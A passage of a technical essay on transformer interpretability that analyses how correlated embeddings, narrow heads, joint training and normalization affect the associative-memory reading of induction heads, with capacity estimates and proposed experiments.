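score of j = ρ_u + ρ_v + (m − 2)ρ_u ρ_v.

The correct output's lead over the other members of its group is (1 − ρ_u)(1 − ρ_v), whatever the size of the group. If both inner products are 0.5, this lead falls from 1 to 0.25. If both are 0.8, it falls to 0.04, well below the noise in the simplified model. The matrix then still retrieves the right group but often the wrong member, which is one way an induction head could come to match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

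A weak resemblance among *all* tokens can do more damage. In the larger example, suppose the input embeddings share a component that makes their average inner product 0.01, and the output embeddings do too. This is less than the typical random inner product of 0.016. But all 128,000 stored pairs now add a response in the same direction for every input, which raises each output's score by about 12.8. The increase varies between outputs with a spread of about 2, twice the signal, because some output embeddings happen to align better with the shared component than others.

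Gradient descent can largely remove this problem. By Lemma 2, when all answers are equally common, the first step from zero weights subtracts the average input, which removes the shared component. A plain sum of outer products therefore overstates the problem for a trained matrix in this case. It is a more realistic model for groups of similar tokens, which still resemble one another after the overall average is subtracted.

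### How many pairs fit

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how many one-to-one input-output pairs, N, a d × d matrix can hold if it must score each input's correct output above all others. With random Gaussian embeddings, the maximum load, N ln N / d², is 1/8 for the plain sum of outer products and 1/2 for the best possible matrix. These thresholds are exact only as d and N grow without bound. At practical sizes, the matrices Giorlandino and colleagues trained held somewhat more pairs than the theory predicts.

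The noise estimate explains the limit of 1/8. For large N, the difference between a correct and a wrong score has mean 1 and variance of about 2N/d², so the chance that it is negative is roughly exp(−d²/4N). To expect fewer than one error among the roughly N² such comparisons, d²/4N must exceed 2 ln N, which is the same as a load below 1/8.

In 128 dimensions, these limits allow about 350 pairs for the plain sum and 1,160 for the best matrix. In 4,096 dimensions, they allow about 174,000 and 628,000. The simplified model's load of 0.017 is far below both limits, while the larger example's load of 0.09 is close to the limit for the plain sum.

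The plain sum produces correct scores that vary widely, so some are higher than they need to be while others fall below a competitor. The best matrix does better because, near capacity, it raises every correct score just above the level that the strongest competitor is likely to reach. Giorlandino and colleagues found this pattern in matrices trained with cross-entropy. A trained matrix can therefore retrieve every pair correctly with coefficients that differ from those of the plain sum, which matters when comparing weights and not only recall scores.

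The best matrix also has the same capacity whether or not the embeddings vary equally in all directions. If they are Gaussian but vary more along some directions than others, a suitable change to W compensates exactly, provided no direction has zero variance. The argument assumes that the embeddings are independent draws, so it does not cover groups of near-identical tokens.

Unequal frequencies make the problem harder. Gradient steps store common pairs more strongly, and if inputs are correlated, common tokens also interfere with rare ones. Suppose one token is 50 times as common as another and their embeddings have an inner product of 0.1. At the start of training, the common token's updates change the rare token's scores about five times as much as the rare token's own updates do. The model therefore first predicts the common token's answer for the rare token, and can learn the correct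 answer only after the common token's error has shrunk. *Muon Learns Facts Better* credits Cabannes, Simsek and Bietti with analyzing this effect, and Kim and colleagues with later work on power-law frequencies.

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti had earlier studied how the error depends on the dimension d and the number of training examples. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), they used random embeddings of length one and compared different weightings of the stored pairs. The best error rate came from giving the same weight to every pair that had appeared at least once. With this weighting, if the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), the error due to limited dimension shrinks as d^(−(β−1)). This is the share of the text left over if the memory holds only about the d most common tokens. With β = 1.5, halving the error would take four times as many dimensions.

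This rate is the best possible only among methods that use random embeddings, so learned ones might do better. Giorlandino and colleagues also point out that the analysis assumes the number of possible outputs does not grow with the dimension, which makes the task closer to sorting inputs into a few classes than to predicting the next token.

The optimizer can also equalize the weights. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) describes how Muon, in its exact form, sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to 1. If the embeddings are orthonormal and the gradient is a sum of pairs weighted by frequency, this gives common and rare pairs the same weight. If the embeddings are correlated, the singular directions no longer match individual pairs, so the weights are only approximately equal.

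### When similarity carries information

Correlation between embeddings has so far only been a source of errors, but it is useful in some tasks where the answer depends on how tokens resemble one another. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, designed such a task, called latent concept association. Each token corresponds to a string of m binary features, so there are 2^m tokens. The model must name a hidden target token given a context made mostly of tokens with similar features, plus some random ones. The similar tokens never include the target, so the model cannot rely on copying.

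In an example with three binary features, the target is 101 and the context tokens are 001, 111 and 100, each of which differs from the target in one feature. A memory with orthogonal embeddings can find the target by storing a pair from every token to each of its three neighbors. Averaged over the context, 101 scores 1 because it is a neighbor of all three context tokens. The next-best tokens, 000, 011 and 110, score 2/3. This memory uses eight dimensions and 24 stored pairs.

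Learned embeddings allow a smaller solution. Each token can be represented by a three-dimensional vector with +1 for every feature that is 1 and −1 for every feature that is 0. The average of the three context vectors is (1/3, −1/3, 1/3), which points in the same direction as the vector for the target, 101. The inner product of this average with the target's vector is 1, and with any other token's vector it is at most 1/3. Three dimensions are therefore enough, and the matrix between the embeddings and the output can be the identity.

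In the one-layer transformers that Jiang and colleagues trained, attention gathered information from the context and the value matrix acted as an associative memory. The embeddings could also become low-rank, lying mostly along a few directions. So learned embeddings do not by themselves rule out interpreting a matrix as a memory, but the vectors used to look up items in that memory may be related to each other.

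Jiang and colleagues also tested larger models on 21,919 factual prompts. Adding a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before a prompt about the Eiffel Tower made the models more likely to rank the false answer above the true one, and repeating the sentence strengthened the effect. A word only related to the false answer, such as "France" for "French", could have the same effect. Related words in the context can therefore influence which fact a model retrieves, but the tests do not show that the geometry of the embeddings is the cause, because every later layer could contribute.

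### Facts stored in the embeddings themselves

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compared frozen and learned embeddings directly. They trained models to memorize the connections of a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each training example gave one node and asked for a neighbor. Writing Φ(u) for the embedding of node u, they distinguished two ways of storing the edges:

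| | Associative memory | Geometric memory |
|---|---|---|
| Score of v given u | Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v) | Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v) |
| Embeddings | arbitrary and near-orthogonal | arranged according to the graph |
| Location of the edges | W, as a sum of outer products | the embeddings |
| Nodes that never occurred together | score near zero | score can reflect their distance in the graph |

These are the simplest forms. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also count a memory as geometric if the structure is in a later layer, or if a separate probe is needed to extract the distances.

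Learned embeddings can encode a relation that is absent from the data. For example, in a chain of three nodes a, b and c, the training examples contain a with b and b with c, but never a with c. In an associative memory, the score for the pair (a, c) is only noise. In a geometric memory, both a and c have to be close to b. If the vectors have length one and both inner products with b are 0.8, the inner product of a and c is at least 0.28. If both inner products with b are 0.5, however, a and c can still be orthogonal, so a geometric memory can also store which nodes are neighbors without storing anything about more distant nodes.

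The main experiment used a graph in which up to 10,000 separate paths lead from a single root. The models trained on the graph's edges and on examples of path-finding, in which they received the last node of a path and had to list the nodes from the root to it. The first node after the root is the hard one to predict, because a model using an associative memory would have to look up the previous node up to ten times, without any training signal for the steps in between. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning this should take time that grows exponentially with the length of the path.

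Nevertheless, transformers learned the task. After training on 75% of the paths, with a loss on the first node alone, they predicted the first node of the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts on the largest graphs. The transformers learned more similar embeddings for the first and last nodes of the same path than for nodes from different paths, so they could choose the first node closest to the given last one. This was true even of paths they had seen only as separate edges. In a preliminary test, models with frozen embeddings failed at the task.

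The structure also appeared in models trained only on edges, so it did not depend on the path-finding examples. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the large models were not forced to use geometry by a lack of room for an associative memory, because a layer of width m can store about m² associations, or roughly 160,000 for their width of 400. By the threshold of Giorlandino and colleagues, a single linear matrix of width 384 holds only about 8,000 one-to-one pairs. Twelve layers with nonlinear feed-forward blocks may well hold enough, but the m² estimate alone does not show that they do.

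Their experiments on tiny graphs, including a 4 × 4 grid and a ring of 15 nodes, are better evidence. With frozen embeddings and one trainable layer between them and the output, the models memorized all the edges. In a simple linear network of this kind, the storage must be associative because only the middle matrix can change. When the embeddings were also trainable, the models arranged them according to the graph. This happened in transformers, in Mamba (a sequence model without attention) and in the linear network, and in wide models it happened even without weight decay or dropout. Gradient descent thus produced a geometric solution when the embeddings were trainable, even though an associative one was available.

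Speed does not explain the preference for the geometric solution either. In the widest models, the associative solution took as few as two gradient steps, while the geometric one took about 100 on a tiny version of the path graph. The geometric solution is also not much more compact. On sparse graphs such as paths and rings, the associative one needs at most about twice the description length. In a two-layer model with only embeddings, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training favors the smoothest patterns on the graph, which carry information about distance because they change little from a node to its neighbors. They do not have a full explanation for deeper models, and they suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of storage.

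These results concern facts stored in the weights, and none of the experiments tested an induction head. In the simplified model, W_F is the closest counterpart to the memorized graph because it stores the global bigram table, which is a graph with edges from each character to its likely successors. The induction head's own memories pair each token only with another form of itself, so they contain no chains of relations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for facts that do not depend on one another.

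A geometric memory for the bigrams could still affect the induction head, because both use the same embeddings. If learning the bigrams brings q and Q to an inner product of 0.8, they become harder for the head to distinguish, even though copying doesn't require them to be similar. This effect is inferred from the interference calculation, and its strength in a given model depends on how similar the embeddings become.

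### How orthogonal real embeddings are

There is evidence both for and against near-orthogonality in trained models, but it concerns different kinds of vectors. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) assumes orthogonal embeddings and cites several earlier studies for the claim that they are nearly orthogonal in practice. Its vectors represent whole queries, such as a subject together with a relation, and the corresponding answers. Two such queries can have nearly orthogonal representations deep inside a model even if the embeddings of their individual words are similar.

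Well-known regularities in token embeddings are evidence against near-orthogonality. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mention the finding that the vector from "cow" to "calf" often has the same direction as the vector from "cat" to "kitten". If the embeddings were nearly orthogonal, these two vectors would be nearly perpendicular, because their inner product is a signed sum of four inner products between different words, each close to zero. The low-rank structure that Jiang and colleagues report and the clustering in the graph experiments also depart from randomness, though both come from small models trained on synthetic tasks.

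None of this shows how much token embeddings overlap in a current language model, but anyone with access to the weights can measure it by scaling every embedding to length one and computing the inner products between all pairs, or a large sample of them. Random embeddings would give an average of zero and a spread of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. The average is as important to check as the spread, since an average of only 0.01 was enough to ruin the plain sum in the example above. Listing each token's nearest neighbors also helps, because a few very similar tokens hardly change the overall spread but can greatly reduce the margin between those tokens.

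The same measurement is also needed for the vectors that enter a memory. In the simplified model, the vectors entering W_K² are tags, produced by a random remapping that roughly preserves the inner products between different tokens. So if q and Q have similar embeddings, the tags "after q" and "after Q" are similar.

The character task is also a mild test of how trained embeddings behave in a language model, because its vocabulary is small. Its 65 characters can have linearly independent embeddings in 128 dimensions, which is enough for a matrix to store any set of pairs exactly. Linear independence is impossible when there are more tokens than dimensions.

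### How to test the memory reading

The test requires two runs of the same model with the same initial weights and batches, one with frozen embeddings and one with trainable ones. At each checkpoint of the second run, the recall scores are computed twice, once with the initial embeddings and once with the current ones. If only the score with the initial embeddings falls, the weights still store the intended pairs, but in terms of the current embeddings, and the associative-memory interpretation still holds. If both scores are low while in-context accuracy is high, the intended pairs no longer describe how the model works.

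A geometric memory can also rank the right outputs first, so a high recall score is not enough by itself. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a further test that would suit W_F. They express the trained matrix in the main directions of the embeddings and keep only the diagonal entries, which removes all links between different directions. If the model still ranks every true neighbor above every other node, the embeddings themselves contain the graph. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because a different diagonal might have worked.

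Similarity plots can also mislead. In some of their models, neighboring nodes had very different embeddings, while nodes two steps apart had similar ones. Checking only whether neighbors are similar would miss this structure, and projecting the embeddings into three dimensions can suggest a global pattern when there is only a local one.

| Measurement in the unfrozen run | Memory reading supported | Sign of failure |
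|---|---|---|
| Recall score with current embeddings | high when in-context accuracy is high | low while accuracy stays high |
| Inner products between embeddings | average near 0, spread near 1/√d | a clear common component, or groups of similar tokens |
| Scores of wrong pairs, relative to the correct ones | spread near √(2/d + N/d²) | scores follow similarity or distance in the bigram graph |
| W_F reduced to its diagonal | bigram predictions are lost | bigram predictions survive |

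The signs in the last three rows differ in how strongly they count against the associative-memory reading. Correlated embeddings invalidate the simple noise estimate, but a matrix can still store and retrieve the intended pairs. It is stronger evidence against the reading if the bigram predictions persist when W_F is reduced to its diagonal, because the associations are then no longer specific to that matrix.

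When the vocabulary is smaller than the embedding dimension, one can also check whether W_F still contains terms from earlier values of the output embeddings. By Lemma 2, the learned part of W_F in the frozen run outputs only vectors in the 65-dimensional span of the output embeddings, out of 128 dimensions. In the unfrozen run, a large component outside the span of the *current* output embeddings would show that older terms remain.

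The comparison should also continue well after accuracy levels off. On the tiny path graph, the geometric solution took about fifty times as many steps as the associative one. Those figures come from separate runs with learned and frozen embeddings, so they do not show a single model moving from the associative solution to the geometric one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues believe that models usually do make this change, partly because earlier studies found that models memorize facts well before their representations become organized. If so, researchers who stop the test as soon as the model can copy would see a working associative memory and miss the later change.

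If the two runs differ, a third can help explain why. The third run uses the final embeddings from the unfrozen run, keeps them frozen, and trains the other matrices from scratch. If the result resembles the unfrozen run, the structure of the embeddings caused the difference. If it resembles the frozen run, the cause was the embeddings changing during training.

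## Training all the matrices together

Even apart from its frozen embeddings, the simplified model trains far fewer matrices than an ordinary transformer, which trains all of them at once, usually in heads much narrower than the residual stream. Each restriction in the model, or in the proof about it, removes something different:

| Restriction | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Query matrices equal to the identity | the redundancy of two factors, and its effect on learning speed |
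| Heads as wide as the residual stream | the limit that a narrow head puts on the rank of its matrices |
| Frozen value and output matrices | movement of the tags while W_K² learns to match them |
| One matrix trained at a time | feedback between matrices |

### Two factors in place of one matrix

An ordinary head at position t scores position s with the inner product of W_K x_s and W_Q x_t. This equals x_tᵀ M x_s, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K is the query-key product, so W_K and W_Q affect attention only through M. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_K with A W_K and W_Q with (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q leaves M unchanged. A recall score for a factored head has to use M, because W_K alone could look like noise even in a head that works perfectly.

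Fixing W_Q at the identity removes this redundancy, but it also changes how M learns. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. A gradient step of size η in the simplified model changes M by −ηG. If both factors are trainable, the same step changes M by

−η (W_Qᵀ W_Q G + G W_Kᵀ W_K),

plus a term of order η². The outer products in G still reach M, but they first pass through the current factors.

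If both factors are zero, this change is zero, and so is every later one. The proofs that start from zero weights therefore need a merged matrix, and they can't justify the zero start just by calling it an approximation of a small random one. With small random factors, the head does learn, but slowly at first. If their entries have variance 1/d, W_Qᵀ W_Q acts on average like the identity multiplied by d_h/d, where d_h is the head dimension. For d_h = 128 and d = 4,096, this factor is 1/32.

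Learning then speeds up as the factors grow. Suppose one pair has strength s = qk, with equal contributions q and k from the two factors, and a constant gradient g pushes s upward. In a merged matrix, s grows at the constant rate g, while in a factored one it grows exponentially, at the rate 2gs. Starting from 0.01, with g = 1, the merged strength reaches 1 at about time 1 and 10 at about time 10. The factored strength takes until time 2.3 to reach 1, but reaches 10 by time 3.5. So a sudden rise in attention can come from the factoring alone.

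Factoring also favors the pairs with the largest gradients. Suppose a second pair has half the gradient of the first and the two use separate directions in the factors. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 5 in a merged matrix but only 0.3 in a factored one. Bietti and colleagues mention that factored matrices may have extra regularizing effects of this general kind, which their simplified model leaves out. Real gradients shrink as predictions improve, so the weaker pair can catch up later. But I expect memories for rare tokens to lag further behind in an ordinary head than the simplified model suggests.

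### What a narrow head can store

The query and key matrices of an ordinary head have only d_h rows, so the rank of M is at most d_h. Bietti and colleagues argue that the memory interpretation extends to such products. The reason is that a random projection roughly preserves inner products. Let R be a d_h × d matrix whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1/d_h. For vectors u and v of length one,

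(Ru)ᵀ(Rv) ≈ uᵀv, with an error of typical size 1/√d_h if u and v are nearly orthogonal.

If W_Q stays fixed at R and only W_K is trained, each gradient step that would have stored the pair (u, v) in the merged matrix instead adds a multiple of (Rv)uᵀ to W_K. The head stores the same pair, but with the output vector v shortened to Rv. The score is close to the intended one when the query is v and close to zero when the query is another vector.

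How close depends on the head dimension. The table gives the size of the overlaps for two common head dimensions, with the largest overlaps calculated from the same √(2 ln n) estimate as before.

| | d_h = 64 | d_h = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap, 1/√d_h | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| Compared with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions | 8 times as large | 5.7 times as large |
| Spread of the correct score, √(2/d_h) | 0.18 | 0.125 |
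| Largest overlap with 1,000 other tokens | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Largest overlap with 128,000 other tokens | 0.61 | 0.43 |

A head compares only the tokens in its context, so the row for 1,000 tokens is usually the relevant one. In that row, a correct score near 1 is still higher than the strongest competing score, though in a 64-dimensional head the margin is only about three times the spread of the correct score. The recall score is a stricter test because it ranks an output against the whole vocabulary.

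Besides the overlap 1/√d_h, there is noise from storing many pairs in the same matrix. If W_K stores N pairs separately, every pair responds slightly to every input, which adds noise with a variance of about N/(d d_h). For 128,000 pairs and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.49 with d_h = 128 and 0.70 with d_h = 64. The strongest competitor in the vocabulary would then score well above 1, and the plain sum would fail. By the same estimate, it starts to fail at roughly 26,000 pairs for d_h = 128 and 14,000 for d_h = 64.

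Whether this matters depends on what the head has to store. Five fixed triggers need a matrix of rank five, which any of these heads can hold exactly. With random triggers, the head must handle the whole vocabulary, but it can do this with one linear map instead of storing a separate association for each token. The tag "after k" is a linear transformation of the embedding of k. If W_K undoes that transformation and then applies R, the key for the tag is Rw_E(k), which is also the query for k. This works for every token and removes the noise that grows with N.

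This solution also works for tokens that were never triggers in training, as long as their embeddings lie in the space the map covers. But unlike the list, it can't leave out particular tokens. In a trained head with a large vocabulary, a working M may therefore be better described as a projection that compares tokens than as a table with one entry per token.

The previous-token head has a similar limit. With random position embeddings, W_K¹ must store 255 separate pairs for a text of 256 tokens, which is more than the rank of a narrow head. Sinusoidal position embeddings avoid this because moving back by one position is the same rotation everywhere in the text. Musat and colleagues use four frequencies, so their previous-position map has rank only eight.

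### Value matrices that move

Freezing W_V¹ and W_O¹ fixes the tags, so W_K² can learn the direction "after k" over hundreds of steps without that direction changing. If those two matrices are also trained, the tags change and old entries in W_K² weaken, as they do when embeddings drift.

The match between a token and its tag now depends on a longer product, w_E(k)ᵀ W_K² W_O¹ W_V¹ w_E(k). Training can strengthen the match by changing W_K², by changing the tag to fit the existing W_K², or both. A low recall score computed with the initial tags would therefore be weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the match. The tags have to come from the current matrices, as the embeddings do.

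Training the value matrices also lets a head copy only part of the previous token's stream. A random remapping copies everything, including the position, so later matrices must filter out what isn't useful. A trained value matrix can remove the position before it enters the current token's stream. In a narrow head, the matrix probably has to be selective, because everything the head writes must pass through d_h dimensions. The tags then have overlaps of about 1/√d_h even before the second head compares them, unless training produces a better arrangement.

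This weakens the claim that the model stores a given association in a given matrix, though the circuit is still possible to build. That claim made the simplified model easy to interpret.

### Feedback between the matrices

The three-step proof updates W_O², W_K² and W_K¹ once each, in that order, so no matrix is adjusted after a later one changes. In joint training, all three are updated repeatedly, and a change in one affects the next updates to the others. For example, sharper attention gives the output matrix a cleaner version of the token to be copied. This improves the output matrix's predictions, which increases the gradient for attention.

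The simplified model does allow this feedback among its three trained matrices, and one of Bietti and colleagues' measurements shows an effect of it. W_K¹ learned to attend to the previous token much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. They suggest that the circuit needs a correct tag only at the first appearance of each trigger, which is usually early in the text. After that, the model can already find the answer, so later positions get little gradient. A recall score averaged over all positions can therefore stay low while the model's predictions are nearly perfect, so they also computed the score for W_K¹ over shorter windows.

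The slowest matrix can also differ from one data set to another. Bietti and colleagues suspect from their recall scores that having few triggers, or only rare ones, delays W_O², while random triggers delay the key matrices. A proof that trains the matrices in separate stages can show that each stage succeeds, but it provides little information about which matrix will be slowest when they are trained together.

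### The run with every parameter trained

Bietti and colleagues checked their simplifications by training a more standard model on the bigram task. They trained every parameter, including the embeddings, used an MLP with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), and applied layer normalization before each block. Its recall scores looked similar to those of the simplified model.

This is useful evidence that the associative-memory account can still hold without the restrictions, but it comes from one figure on one synthetic task, with all the changes made at once. The curves could look the same if trained embeddings weakened the stored pairs and normalization compensated. Separating the effects of the three changes would take eight runs, one for each combination, preferably repeated with several random seeds.

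Recall scores would also not show a large change in the strengths or the noise. I think the result supports the claim that such a model *can* store the same pairs, but only weakly supports claims about speed or exact weights.

### From separate stages to one trajectory

Later theory removed some of the training restrictions but usually kept or added others. Nichani, Damian and Lee (*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, 2024) studied two-layer transformers that learn to use the transitions in their context to continue Markov chains, sequences in which the next token depends on the current one. Muşat and colleagues describe the training as still staged. The model also had a disentangled residual stream, in which each layer's output is appended to the stream instead of added to it. This prevents the outputs from interfering with each other, but it doubles the stream's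 width with every single-head layer.

Muşat and colleagues (2025) kept the disentangled stream but trained all the matrices together instead of in stages. Their model has a merged query-key matrix in each layer, no value matrices and a linear output layer. The task is the item-label lookup described earlier, but the items, labels and positions are random vectors that change with each sequence, so memorizing them would not help the model.

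If each vector has D entries, the model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 for D = 64. For any D, the theorem confines these weights to the 19-dimensional family mentioned earlier. Rotating all the items and labels together doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it can't change the average gradient. Only multiples of the identity stay the same under every rotation, so each block of weights between item and label vectors reduces to one number. A similar argument leaves two numbers for each block between positions, one for "same position" and one for "matching item or label". The first layer has 3 of these numbers, the second has 12 and the output has 4.

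Only three of the 19 ended up large in their experiment:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the query attend to the label that has fetched a matching item.
- γ returns the label that the second head has fetched.

Together these three form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero throughout training, the three grew in almost the same way and slightly faster. At least in this task, the circuit can form without temporary help from other parts of the model. Finding the circuit at the end of training wouldn't show this, because another part could help early and then disappear.

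### How context length slows the circuit

Muşat and colleagues could analyze the whole course of training because they had only these three numbers to follow. They proved that for N item-label pairs, γ reaches 1/2 after a time proportional to N, while β and then α take a time proportional to N². This is the same output-first order as in the three-step proof.

The powers of N arise because attention starts out uniform. The right label makes up about 1/(2N) of the second head's initial average, so the gradient on γ is proportional to 1/N. The gradient on β contains this factor twice, once because the second head gives the right position little weight and once because the first head has copied the matching item there with little weight. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to appear, and measurements at different values of N followed the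 predicted curve.

If the theorem held exactly, the head would take about a thousand times as long to form with a context 32 times as long, but I doubt that this carries over to language models. The theorem assumes a loss only on the final query, which always has the full list as context. A language model has a loss at every token, and the tokens near the start of a text have short contexts however long the text is. The circuit could form first from the loss at these early positions, which would agree with the faster learning of early positions in the bigram task. Muşat and colleagues also suggest that repeated words in natural text shorten the effective context by bringing related items closer together.

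The proof also assumes orthonormal inputs, zero initialization, infinitesimally small steps and a query that always refers to the last pair. Training slows down because a weak signal is averaged with many other terms, which can happen under much weaker assumptions, but the exact quadratic scaling depends more on the ones listed here.

### A 28-dimensional family that includes memorized pairs

Nothing in the 2025 task can be memorized, so it can't be used to study how an induction head competes with stored statistics. The 2026 theory by Musat and colleagues adds memorization by including common tokens that are usually followed by a particular token, as described earlier. For instance, "Alan" might usually be followed by "Turing", but by another surname in some texts. The embeddings of rare tokens change between sequences, so the model can't memorize them.

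For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the query-key products and the output matrix now stay within a family of 28 dimensions:

| Part | 2025 model | 2026 model | Options in the 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query-key product | 3 | 4 | same token, partner token, same position, previous position |
| Second query-key product | 12 | 16 | the same four, with the query and the key each read from the original stream or from the first head's output |
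| Output matrix | 4 | 8 | same token or partner, read from any of four places |
| Total | 19 | 28 | |

The nine extra dimensions are the places where the model can use the partner map. One of them, δ, predicts a token's usual partner directly from the current token, as W_F does in the simplified model.

Musat and colleagues trained such a model with a width of 128 on nine-token sequences, using a vocabulary of 16 common and 64 rare tokens. Of the 28 coefficients, only α, β, γ and δ grew appreciably. They then kept only chosen directions in the trained weights and measured accuracy on two tests. The in-context test uses only rare tokens, so the answer must come from the sequence. The memory test uses only common tokens and leaves the relevant pair out of the sequence.

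| Directions kept | Training loss | In-context accuracy | Memory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ, δ | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β, γ | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 4.34 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Removing α, β or γ from the induction circuit reduced in-context accuracy to 0.05 or less. Surprisingly, the whole model scored only 0.22 in the memory column, even though δ alone scored 0.99, which shows that the weights store the memorized pairs almost perfectly. Presumably the induction head copies some other token from the context and outweighs the stored answer. Testing only the model's predictions would suggest that it had barely learned the pairs.

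### What the 2026 theory proves and what it assumes

The proof again uses changes to the data that leave its distribution the same. Relabeling the common tokens does not change the average gradient as long as partners stay together. A block of the gradient that links tokens to tokens must therefore have the same form for every token. It can contain only a link from each token to itself, a link to its partner and a uniform link to every token, and the uniform part vanishes if the embeddings average to zero. For blocks that link tokens to positions, a suitable shift of all positions reverses the sign of every position embedding, so each block equals its own negative and must be zero.

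The theorem allows all the query-key products and the output matrix to train at once, which is a real advance on separate stages. Besides the orthonormal embeddings, fixed value matrices and whole-distribution gradients already mentioned, it still assumes the following:

- The embeddings are frozen, and those of the common tokens average to zero. Without the second condition the family is only approximately closed.
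- Each head's query and key matrices form a single trainable matrix.
- Each output-value map writes into its own orthogonal subspace.
- All partner pairs are interchangeable, and the blocks of related tokens have random positions.

Musat and colleagues only sketch an argument for trainable values. If the output-value maps can change, the subspaces that hold tokens and positions can rotate or mix, and the proof would have to track every intermediate vector. They expect the same kind of structure to remain when tokens mix only with tokens and positions only with positions, but they leave the full argument to later work. The same applies to query and key matrices that train separately. The most general of these theorems therefore still relies on the simplifications at the start of this chain, merged queries and frozen values.

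The fixed subspaces also require a width that doubles with each added layer in a model with one head per layer. Two layers take 128 dimensions in this setup, so twelve would take 131,072. Ordinary models are much narrower than that, so their subspaces have to overlap.

The number 28 depends just as much on token pairs being interchangeable. In the bigram task of Bietti and colleagues, t comes before h with one probability and q before u with another, so relabeling the characters changes the data. Musat and colleagues give a general recipe that puts two token pairs in the same group if relabeling can turn one into the other, and the number of allowed token maps equals the number of groups. If no relabeling leaves the data unchanged, 65 characters give 65² = 4,225 maps instead of two, which removes most of the simplification.

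The theorem shows that weights that start in the family stay in it, but not that weights from outside move toward it. Musat and colleagues observed that movement in their experiments but did not prove it. The two-layer model has about 49,000 trainable parameters. If its starting weights pointed in a random direction, the family's 28 dimensions would account for about 0.06% of their squared length, so a random start is almost entirely outside the family.

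In their run, the weights became more aligned with the family during training, but this can happen because the part of the weights inside the family grows, even if the part outside never shrinks. In the ablation table, removing what lay outside the four main directions lowered the loss from 1.41 to 1.06, which suggests that something there was still raising the loss. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by starting the weights at zero, which lies inside its family, but a model with separate query and key factors could not learn from that start.

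### How long memorized pairs delay the induction head

The competition between δ and the induction head is where this theory comes closest to a prediction about real training. Its suppression factor, f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v, is the share of the data that memorization cannot answer. Suppose 10% of queries are rare tokens, and 20% of the common ones have an unusual successor in the current text. Then f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0.2, and the factor is

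0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

If the gradient were 0.28 times its normal size all along the path, gradient descent with small steps would follow the same path more slowly, and the induction head would take about 3.6 times as long to form. Without unusual successors, the factor would fall to 0.1 and the head would take ten times as long. A relevant pair that occurs four times in a long context, instead of once, would roughly cancel the factor of 0.28.

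The estimate of 3.6 depends on several things:

- **Timing.** The factor applies in full only once the memorized answer is nearly certain. For an error term of about 1%, δ has to be near 9 with 80 tokens, and above 16 with 128,000. The suppression is weaker before that.
- **Chance repeats.** The proof assumes that the query's usual partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the context. Otherwise there is an extra error of order n(1 − f_r)/C, for n context pairs and C common tokens. With four pairs, 16 common tokens and f_r = 0.1, this is 0.23 before unknown constants, nearly as large as the factor itself.
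- **The optimizer.** The theorem is about the plain gradient. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so it would undo part of the suppression. If random variation between batches dominates that estimate and comes only from the unanswered queries, the delay would be nearer √3.6, or 1.9.

Musat and colleagues also drew 90% of the tokens in their main run from the rare ones, so the factor was at least 0.9 and the predicted delay was at most about 11%. Memorization appeared first in that run, but the run can't confirm a 3.6-fold delay. A direct test would train the same model at several values of f_r and f_v, with both plain gradient descent and Adam, and compare when in-context accuracy rises.

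## Adding layer normalization and nonlinear feed-forward layers

The simplified model omits layer normalization and replaces the nonlinear feed-forward layers with a single linear matrix. Bietti and colleagues restored both components in the run where they trained every parameter, but they also trained the embeddings in that run, so the results don't isolate the effect of either component. Normalization changes how training strengthens a stored pair. A nonlinear feed-forward layer can store things that no single matrix can, which also affects how the task is divided among the layers.

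Normalization here means dividing a vector by its length. RMSNorm, a common variant, then multiplies it by √d and usually by a learned scale for each coordinate. Classic layer normalization also subtracts the average of the entries first.

### The gradient through a normalized memory

Bietti and colleagues derive the gradient for a memory W when the model divides the output Wx by its length before scoring the possible next tokens. Writing h = Wx/‖Wx‖,

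∇L(W) = Σ_k E_x[ (π̂(k|x) − π(k|x)) / ‖Wx‖ · (I − hhᵀ) w_U(k) xᵀ ].

This is the gradient from Lemma 1 except for the factor 1/‖Wx‖ and the matrix I − hhᵀ, which both come from differentiating h. Making Wx longer doesn't change h, so only changing the direction of Wx can lower the loss. The matrix I − hhᵀ therefore removes the part of w_U(k) that points along Wx. The factor 1/‖Wx‖ appears because a given change to Wx turns it less when Wx is longer.

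To see what this does to a stored pair, suppose Wx starts as random noise of length one, perpendicular to all the output embeddings. Training then adds the correct output with strength α, so that Wx = noise + α w_U(y). The normalized score of the correct output is α/√(1 + α²). For the same prediction error, the next update adds (1 + α²)^(−3/2) times as much strength as it would without normalization:

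| Strength α already stored | Normalized score | Size of the next addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
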